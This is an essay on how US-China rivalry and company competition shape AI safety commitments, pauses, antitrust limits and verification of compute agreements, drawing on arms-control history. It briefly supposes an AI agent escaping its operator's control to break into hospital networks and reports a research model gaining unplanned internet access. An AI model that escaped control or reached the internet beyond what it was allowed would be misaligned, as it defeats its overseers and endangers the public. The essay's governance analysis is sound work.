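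The government's need for the best models also limited how far it would go. In April, while the designation under the 2018 law was in force, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model.

### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead in AI.

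The two executives cited rivalry between states, but Google had other reasons too. In 2022 it had won a share of a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and the pledge limited what it could sell under such deals. A new administration that wanted closer ties between technology companies and the military had also taken office two weeks earlier. Five months later, Google received a Pentagon AI agreement the same size as Anthropic's.

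The decision is partial evidence that rivalry between states weakens the limits companies set on AI. Because Google did not drop any test of its models, the decision is stronger evidence about what companies will let customers do with AI than about how carefully they build it.

### Promises that depend on competitors

The largest developers' safety policies take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind said its adoption of safety measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

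Neither clause mentions nationality. A careless release by xAI in California could trigger OpenAI's clause as easily as one by DeepSeek in Hangzhou, so the wording fits competition between companies better than competition between states. A company has some reason to include such a clause, since its restraint protects few people if criminals can get the same help from another company's model. But the clause also lets the least careful developer lower everyone else's standards.

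Anthropic's policy changed the most. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this meant pausing if the company could not put adequate protections in place. A footnote in version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protections.

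On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the commitment with a plan for itself and separate recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The policy describes a collective action problem: if one careful developer stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

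Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had little to do with competitors. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly on safety and put competitiveness first. Some protections also looked impossible for one company to provide, and Anthropic cited a RAND finding that nobody can currently secure a model against the most capable state hackers.

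China does not appear in the announcement, but the point about hackers shows how rivalry between states can matter indirectly. The strictest security is expensive because governments try to steal one another's technology. If they stopped, an AI company could meet a high safety standard more cheaply.

The Pentagon's ultimatum is unlikely to have caused the revision, even though Anthropic published it on the same day that Amodei met Hegseth. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the revision, states that its writer had been pushing for the change for about a year. The revision loosened a promise because of competition, but two days later Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and kept a limit despite the government's threat.

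Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), published in July, keeps two promises to delay. They concern models that could replace all of the company's researchers or roughly double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
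- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their level of safety, and delay if it has to.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, although close races are especially dangerous in several race models. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in that case. The second promise is also hard to trigger. If there are five competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to show that its safeguards are strong, the chance that all five can do so is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A Chinese company that American experts could not inspect would lower that chance further, so distrust between states could keep a promise written with companies in mind from taking effect.

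### China as a lobbying argument

OpenAI's submission to the White House in March 2025 covered far more than safety. It asked for relief from state AI laws, stronger promotion of American AI abroad, more government use of AI, help with building data centres, and freedom to train models on copyrighted work. OpenAI warned that if Chinese developers could use any data while American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". At the time, *The New York Times* was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

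A fair test of companies' sincerity is how they behave when the argument about China is unavailable or would cost them money. OpenAI's record supports the charge that companies use this argument to get what they already wanted. In June 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before to keep its general-purpose models out of the strictest category of the AI Act, arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. OpenAI therefore wanted lighter rules before ChatGPT existed, and it could argue for them without relying on a race with China.

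Sam Altman's testimony to Congress also changed, although the foreign rival was still China. In May 2023 he proposed a government agency that would license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. He may have sincerely changed his mind because DeepSeek had shown that Chinese developers were closer than many Americans believed. A new administration that disliked regulation, or the growth of OpenAI's business, could also have changed it.

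Companies also use the rivalry with China to argue for opposite policies. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, says restricting exports to China helps Huawei and weakens American leadership. Anthropic, which buys chips, says the restrictions protect American leadership and should be tighter. Each company's argument fits its commercial interest, since export limits reduce Nvidia's sales and hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

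The companies have a reasonable reply. In its submission, OpenAI offered to cooperate with the federal government on testing in exchange for relief from state laws, so it was not asking for an end to all oversight. Complying with different state laws takes time, and a foreign competitor may avoid some of that work. Some companies have also given up revenue over China. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based, and an executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that used China only as a talking point would have little reason to do that, although Anthropic may also have hoped to please Washington.

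AI companies wanted lighter rules regardless of rivalry with China, so the rivalry probably isn't the reason they want them, though it may explain why they succeed in getting them. The executives who called Trump before he cancelled the testing order in May 2026 needed an argument that would persuade him, and their argument would have been weaker without the rivalry.

### Slowing down during the race

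OpenAI, a leading developer, stopped work twice in 2026, which shows that competition does not always rule out restraint. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as background a security incident involving Hugging Face (a site for sharing AI models) and early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability.

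After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning continues. In November the company described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

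These decisions count against the claim that a company cannot slow down while states compete. OpenAI paused twice even though relations with China had not improved, and it did not wait for a Chinese company to promise the same. But both pauses were short and followed alarming events in OpenAI's own work. A company might accept an eleven-day pause to fix a fault that could embarrass or endanger it, yet refuse a year-long pause over a danger that nobody has seen.

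The lasting safeguards may burden OpenAI more than the pauses did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If that overhead applied to everything OpenAI ran, a fixed stock of chips would do about a sixth less useful work. OpenAI accepted the overhead without an agreement that anyone else would do the same.

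On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would rise as confidence in safety grew. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but has not decided on the threshold or how developers would pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, 2026). OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage.

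The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ typical probability the model gave to the word that came next

If a model typically gives the correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A better model might give it one in eight, for a perplexity of 8. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and developers already use it, so they could compare models without revealing much about how they built them.

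Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a dangerous model could stay within the limit.

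He objects to the measure, not to the idea of a limit. Two of the industry's fiercest competitors were publicly discussing how to slow down together, less than a year after Anthropic had given competition as a reason for loosening its policy. But neither had accepted a binding limit, and a company near the front may gain from rules that hold back the companies behind it. Gan calculates that a leader can keep its lead through a short pause but not a long one, which suggests that an American agreement could start without Chinese developers but would eventually need them.

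### Agreements that antitrust law might forbid

American antitrust law makes it risky for competing AI companies to agree to slow down, whatever China does. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by leading companies to delay better products looks much like what the act was meant to stop. A safety motive may not protect such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society said such bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court would not accept an argument that competition itself was dangerous.

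Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). This may be hard to prove, because courts require evidence of an agreement and executives can share an opinion without making one. But even a weak case can discourage talks, since lawyers will advise executives not to create evidence that would strengthen it.

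Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of cooperation. Companies can probably share a method for detecting a dangerous model without much legal risk, but a joint limit on capability restricts what they sell. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution was reasonable because companies could use safety as a cover for agreeing to compete less.

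The antitrust obstacle would remain even if the United States and China settled all their differences. It is easier to remove than distrust between states, because Washington can change its own law without another country's consent. In 2015, Congress protected companies from antitrust claims for sharing information about hacking threats. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives those companies a defence against antitrust suits. A president who thought that uncontrolled AI endangered the country could try to use the act to bring developers together, although nobody knows whether a court would accept a limit on AI capability as a national defence measure.

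## Judging which safety work rival states can share

No court can enforce an agreement between the American and Chinese governments the way an American court can enforce a contract between American companies, so each government would want to check what the other was doing. Many agreements between rivals have failed because the two sides could not settle how to check.

### Why arms control is rare

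In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals arm instead of making a deal, much as Fearon asked why they go to war. Arming is expensive, so rivals should prefer to agree on the outcome it would bring and save the money. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why they seldom do, because a state can let inspectors in to prove that it isn't cheating. Coe and Vaynman think the main obstacle is that inspectors would see other things too.

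They call this the transparency-security trade-off: inspection that proves compliance may also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected state. A deal has to meet two conditions. Inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that it doesn't pay. They also must not learn so much that their own government would rather exploit the knowledge, by attacking or arming, than keep the deal. Inspection therefore has to fall within a window:

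detection needed to deter cheating ≤ actual chance of detection ≤ most that is safe for the inspected state

Suppose, with invented numbers, that state B would gain 3 points by cheating but face a 6-point penalty if caught. B stays honest if the chance of detection is at least 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. State A, which sends the inspectors, gets 6 points from the deal. If A broke the deal and used what its inspectors had learned, it would get 2 points plus 5 times the chance of detection, because inspectors who catch more cheating also see more of everything else. A keeps the deal if that chance is no higher than 80%, so both states keep it when the chance of detection is between 50% and 80%.

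There are two ways to end up with no level of inspection that is both safe for B and enough to deter cheating. If B keeps other secrets alongside the banned weapons, A might get 2 + 10 × the chance of detection by breaking the deal. Inspection is then safe for B only up to a 40% chance of detection, which is too low to deter cheating. If instead the weapon were so powerful that cheating gained B 5, the chance of detection would have to reach 83% to deter it, just above the original safe limit.

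In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only cheating, a deal would be possible however tempting the weapon was, because the inspecting state would learn of any cheating at once and be no worse off than without the deal. The trade-off between detecting cheating and exposing other secrets is most severe for weapons that are small, quick to build or hard to tell from civilian goods, and for states that keep a lot secret.

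Some arms deals need no inspectors. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships, which took years to build in yards that spies could watch. The same powers failed to limit aircraft, because factories could switch from airliners to bombers and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its defences were. Talks on freezing strategic nuclear forces failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after spy satellites had made missile silos easy to count.

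Negotiators can also design inspections that detect cheating while revealing fewer secrets. The 1987 treaty abolished missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could miss, so it needed inspectors. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type but not how the permitted ones worked. The Soviet Union could have hidden some violations, but the United States expected to catch enough of them. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that inspections would embarrass their armed forces more than weaken them.

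Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, and the evidence from inside the Soviet government is thin. But unlike hostility alone, the theory explains why the same rivals limited some weapons and not others.

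### Six attempts during the Cold War

In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work. The wartime alliance with the Soviet Union was breaking down, but the two countries were not yet in open confrontation. Under his plan, inspectors would have had wide access, no country could have vetoed a punishment, and the United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It was secretly building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

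Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Zaidi and Dafoe blame the failure of the Baruch Plan on rising tension, fears for sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics. In another, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The plan asked the weaker state to open up immediately in return for a promise that the stronger one would disarm later.

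Two agreements in 1963 did much better, although the rivals had come close to nuclear war over Cuba the previous October. During that crisis, messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype line, the "hotline", which they used during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The line revealed nothing except the messages, and both sides could benefit from it without trusting each other.

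In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had also discussed banning underground tests, but small ones were hard to tell from earthquakes without visiting the site. The Soviet Union offered two or three inspections a year, the United States wanted seven, and the negotiators left underground tests out. Each side could detect the banned kinds of test without leaving its own territory, partly by collecting fallout from the air. The ban held and reduced fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out hundreds more tests underground.

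American officials also considered helping their rival prevent accidents. A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. In June 1962, President Kennedy decided in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* to fit these locks to all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. The United States had a reason to want locks on Soviet weapons too, because one fired without permission would have endangered Americans.

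According to Jeffrey Ding's research, the United States shared the general concept with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues cite this research but write that the United States shared basic designs, which is more than Ding describes. Sharing the concept was possible despite severe hostility because it was simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets, and the Americans did not need to inspect anything. In Hatz's summary, Ding finds that more complex safety technology requires engineers from both sides to work together, which reveals more and requires more trust.

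The United States and the Soviet Union carried out the Joint Verification Experiment during the thaw under Gorbachev. A treaty they signed in 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure the explosions, and American officials had accused the Soviets of cheating. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and a month later Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The Americans' preferred method timed how quickly the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb. The cable might also pick up signals about the weapon's design, so the rules agreed in 1990 let the testing side use equipment to block them. The treaty came into force that December.

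The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was negotiated when relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were unusually relaxed, and after President Nixon had ended the American germ weapons programme. It banned developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at sites that looked like civilian drug and vaccine laboratories.

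In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed bad meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, described the Soviet biological weapons programme to British officials after defecting in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection scheme for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that visits would put commercial and biodefence secrets at risk without reliably catching cheats.

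The level of hostility between the rivals predicts these outcomes poorly. The hotline and test ban followed the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, while the germ weapons treaty failed after a period of détente. An analysis in War on the Rocks similarly finds that arms control is possible in both tense and calmer periods. Six famous cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest looking first at what each side would have to reveal, and then at how well the two get on.

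### How far the nuclear lessons carry over

According to Hatz, critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons stress several differences. A nuclear weapon has one purpose, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the work, experts disagree about the dangers, and the technology changes quickly.

Some of these differences make the trade-off worse. A plant that enriches uranium for bombs leaves particles that inspectors can collect, but according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computing. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma in which states want to limit military technology without giving up its civilian benefits.

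AI secrets are also easier to steal. An inspector could not leave with a Soviet missile, but someone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) has the model.

AI may be easier to inspect in other ways. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Civilian companies own most of the data centres, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites, where inspectors are less likely to see military secrets. That advantage will shrink as armed forces run more of their work on these companies' models and computers.

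The political lessons carry over better than the technical ones. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and each saw a benefit in stopping others from getting the bomb. They doubt that a broad AI agreement will come before the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like. They also warn that rivals will consider a plan unfair if it locks in one country's lead. That warning applies to any American proposal to freeze AI at its current level.

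Nuclear cooperation can also decline. The United States and China opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed official work on the subject, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026, but they did not represent their governments.

### What cooperation could give away

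Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to compare areas of technical work before any treaty exists. They ask about four risks:

- The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere.
- It could help a rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a power grid.
- It could give a hostile partner an opening to do harm, for instance by planting a back door in shared software.

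They then assess four areas. Their main concerns about each are as follows:

| Area | Help with capabilities | Secrets at risk | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Usually little | Details of chips and data-centre security | Back doors in the checking tools |
| Shared protocols and definitions | Little, because they record what both sides know | Few, outside national security topics | States may bend standards to suit their own companies |
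| Shared infrastructure | Tools and computers could speed up other AI work | Details of existing national systems | Misuse of computers, or tampering |
| Evaluations | Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance | Knowledge of hacking or weapons | Access to models and test systems |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research and protocols to be less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against working on the last two. They based this ranking on their own judgement rather than on measurements. They also did not try to weigh the benefits, so a risky project could still be worth more than a safe one that achieves little.

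Verification ranks high only when it means developing methods together, for instance by testing a sealed meter on an old computer that neither side cares about. Installing that meter in a rival's working data centre would reveal much more.

Some joint safety research already happens without a government agreement. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, though most American safety papers had no foreign authors.

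### A warning channel and a joint test

Each broad area of safety work contains very different projects, so the risks of cooperating are best judged project by project. One candidate is a channel for warning a rival about AI incidents. American and Chinese officials discussed such a channel in 2026, and Bucknall and colleagues place incident-reporting standards in the area of protocols. A state could use the channel if, for example, an AI agent had escaped its operator's control and was breaking into hospital networks in several countries.

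1. **Advancing capabilities.** A warning can describe what the agent is doing without explaining how its developer trained it. This risk is small.
2. **Helping the rival.** The message might identify an unknown software flaw that the rival could use in its own attacks. The sender can instead describe the signs of an attack and the steps that stop it, and give details of the flaw once a repair is available.
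3. **Exposing secrets.** The sender admits a failure and reveals something about what its monitoring can detect. A standard form with few fields would limit this, but some embarrassment is unavoidable.
4. **Openings for harm.** A rival could send a false alarm to make hospitals or power companies shut systems down. The receiving government should therefore treat a warning as a lead to check, and be free to ignore it.

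The channel passes if both sides keep the messages narrow. Like the hotline, it needs no inspectors, because one honest warning is useful even if the rival conceals its next accident. But a government may stay silent when the news is embarrassing, as the Soviet authorities did about Sverdlovsk. Silence would be harder to excuse if both sides agreed on what counts as an "incident."

American and Chinese experts might want to test together whether a new model can help someone make a nerve agent. Testing doesn't directly improve a model, although developers sometimes train towards a well-known test. The larger risk is that sharing test methods helps the rival. Testers need techniques that bring out the most a model can do, and the same techniques can make it more capable in use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a simple instruction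 and greatly improved performance on many tasks. A good test of weapons knowledge would also help a government that wanted a model with that knowledge to measure its progress.

The test would expose secrets too, because the questions show which steps chemists consider difficult and how much the testing government knows about them. Finally, the testers might need privileged access to the model, which a hostile partner could use to copy or tamper with it. The American and British institutes accepted such risks when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, but their governments are allies.

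A full joint test therefore does badly on three of the four risks, but a narrower version does much better. Each country could test its own models with its own secret questions, and the two could agree on how to report the results and how many attempts to give a model. They could practise on harmless tasks, or on models whose weights are already public. Each side would have to take the other's results partly on trust unless it could verify them.

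### Accounting for chips and data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verifying a limit on frontier AI into three jobs: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure that known chips are used only as the agreement allows.

New chips are the easiest to track. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. They could then count the chips on site, or compare the site's expected electricity use with its actual use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes both methods. If a site declares 8,000 chips that need about 1 kilowatt each with cooling, a steady reading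 of 10 megawatts would suggest about 2,000 undeclared chips.

A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as novel but not invasive, and video tours led by an auditor as relatively established but relatively invasive.

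Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but about a million would still be unaccounted for.

Satellite images can reveal a large enough data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with computing power equivalent to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. At a tenth of that size, the equipment resembles what hospitals and hotels use, and at a hundredth, the whole site fits in a 12-metre container. One program for finding data centres in satellite images detected every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones.

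Those results assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. Sites of that size may be tolerable for a limit on the largest training runs, but as algorithms improve, a dangerous model will need fewer chips and smaller hidden sites will matter more.

### Inspecting what the chips do

Counting chips doesn't show whether they are training a forbidden model. One solution is for the developer to save copies of the model at regular points in training, along with a record of the data. Inspectors pick some of the stretches in between, run them again and check that they get the same result. If the developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, and rerunning a false one always exposed it, checking 60 at random would catch the developer with this probability:

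1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Inspectors are likely to detect violations even if they rerun only parts of a developer's training, which is necessary for a deal that limits their access. But each part they rerun contains the developer's data, code and weights. Researchers have proposed rerunning these parts on a small, neutral computing cluster that both sides trust, so that only the verdict leaves the cluster.

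A cheat can blame mismatched results on small rounding differences between computers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) removes part of that excuse by showing that verifiers can reproduce a trained model's outputs exactly, without slowing the model down, if they know certain facts about how the developer runs it.

Monitors could also watch the traffic in and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device that would record this traffic for later checks. A more intrusive proposal in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would scan users' prompts and models' answers for forbidden research. Scanning would give high confidence only if it covered nearly every relevant group of chips, and people who use AI for confidential work would have good reason to object.

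The chips could do some of the checking. A secure part of each chip would count the chip's calculations, or use a secret key installed at the factory to sign a report on the software the chip ran. This could reveal very little beyond compliance, but China would have to trust a chip designed by an American company, and might fear a back door or a remote off switch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore also considers separate devices that both sides could examine and then attach to existing machines.

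Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms for readiness. "Near-term" means that a method needs engineering but no basic research, while "needs research" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype. Most of the ratings below are his:

| Method | What it reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large buildings and their cooling | Usable now for large sites |
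| On-site inspection | Chips, layout and security measures | Usable now |
| Register of chips | Who owns which chips, and where | Near-term |
| Timing a chip's replies | Its rough location | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | How hard a site is working | Usable now as a rough check |
| Rerunning parts of training | Data, code and weights, unless a neutral cluster protects them | Needs research |
| Metering on the chip | How much computing it has done | Needs research |

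The methods a treaty would need most are the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that building secure metering into chips would take 18 months to four years, and that getting the new chips into wide enough use would take another four years. A programme that began now would finish between 2032 and the end of 2034. By then, chip-making may have spread to more companies and countries, which would make the chips harder to track.

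Baker and colleagues suggest combining several methods, and describe six largely independent layers. Three are technical and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 87.5% chance. The true figure would be lower, because a government that frightens its scientists into silence weakens whistleblowing and interviews at the same time. The layers that rely on people need little preparation, and a defector did expose the Soviet germ weapons programme, though only after 15 years or more. States will probably be able to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

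States could also take the crude option of making owners switch off any chips that inspectors cannot check well enough, as the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require. Inspectors can confirm that a machine is off without learning what software or data it holds. But everything useful the chips could have done would be lost, and few governments would accept that unless they were badly frightened.

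### A checklist for proposals

These questions can help in judging a proposed area of cooperation. They are ordered so that an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

1. **What harm would it prevent, and does that require the rival's help?** If one state can get most of the benefit by publishing a safety method, it doesn't need an agreement.
2. **Does it depend on the rival keeping a promise?** A warning or a shared definition may be useful even if the rival behaves badly elsewhere. If so, go straight to the fourth question.
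3. **Could each side catch cheating in time to respond?** Start with what it can see from outside, then add the least access that would be enough.
4. **What would the work and any inspection give away?** Apply the four risks to the exact task, and ask how each side would answer.
5. **Would a narrower version keep most of the benefit?** The two sides could work in parallel, use older models or let a third party report only whether each has complied.
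6. **What happens if the rival cheats or walks out?** A state can take more chances on a deal whose collapse it could survive.

Judged by these questions, rival states could start a warning channel now. A ban on the largest training runs would pass the first two questions, but the answer to the third is uncertain if a state works hard at concealment. A ban on military uses of AI would do worse, because the same chips and models are also used for civilian work and the evidence is on secret military networks.

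A state may refuse inspection to protect itself from a rival, though people often take the refusal as proof that it is cheating. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors who wanted to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons, but Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam had reason to fear for his safety, since he lived in those palaces, the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspection by a third party can therefore work only if the inspected state believes that its rival can't use the inspectors as spies.

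Signing an agreement doesn't guarantee compliance. The Soviet Union ran a secret germ weapons program after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. But verification doesn't have to be perfect, because a deal only has to ensure that cheating isn't worth the risk. If each state would take care as long as it expected its rival to, even moderate evidence of the rival's care might be enough.

It is also a mistake to judge the risks of cooperating without considering the risks of not cooperating. An American official who rejects a warning channel because it might reveal a weakness should also count the attacks that Americans would learn about too late without it. Proposals for cooperation can overstate its benefits by describing a prototype as though it were ready to install.

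Judgements also go out of date. Satellites made arms limits possible in 1972 that had been impossible in 1964, and better sensors or secure chips could do the same for limits on AI. More efficient training could have the opposite effect, so a limit that states can check by satellite today may require inspectors inside data centres a few years later.

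## Judging the AI talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, one of the few kinds of cooperation that rivals can start without inspectors. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November that year, and AI came up each time. The agreement counts against the claim that rivalry makes cooperation on AI safety impossible.

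### A scale for the talks

Joint steps on AI safety commit governments to very different degrees:

1. Talk, in which officials exchange views or agree to meet again.
2. Exchange of information, in which one side gives the other something it can use, such as a test method or a warning.
3. Stated restraint, in which both sides promise not to do something but neither can check.
4. Verified restraint, in which each side can find out whether the other is keeping its promise.

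An agreement to exchange information counts only as talk until one of the countries shares some. A step higher on the scale isn't necessarily more useful. For example, an honest warning that an AI agent is attacking hospitals could prevent more harm than a promise that nobody can check.

### Geneva, Lima and the freeze

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold official AI talks when they met in California in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the technology's risks and raised China's misuse of it, while the Chinese team, led by a foreign ministry official responsible for North America, complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second meeting.

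Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, which makes it stated restraint. It required little of either leader, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine, and neither could inspect the other's command systems. But the two governments reached this narrow agreement on AI even though China had suspended talks on nuclear arms control that July over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

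The official AI talks then stopped for more than a year. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that set AI rules, and three days later China proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, they agreed on a trade truce but announced no AI dialogue.

### From Beijing to Washington

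When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials supported the idea for competitive as well as cooperative reasons. They thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Beijing presumably hoped to learn similar things about the United States.

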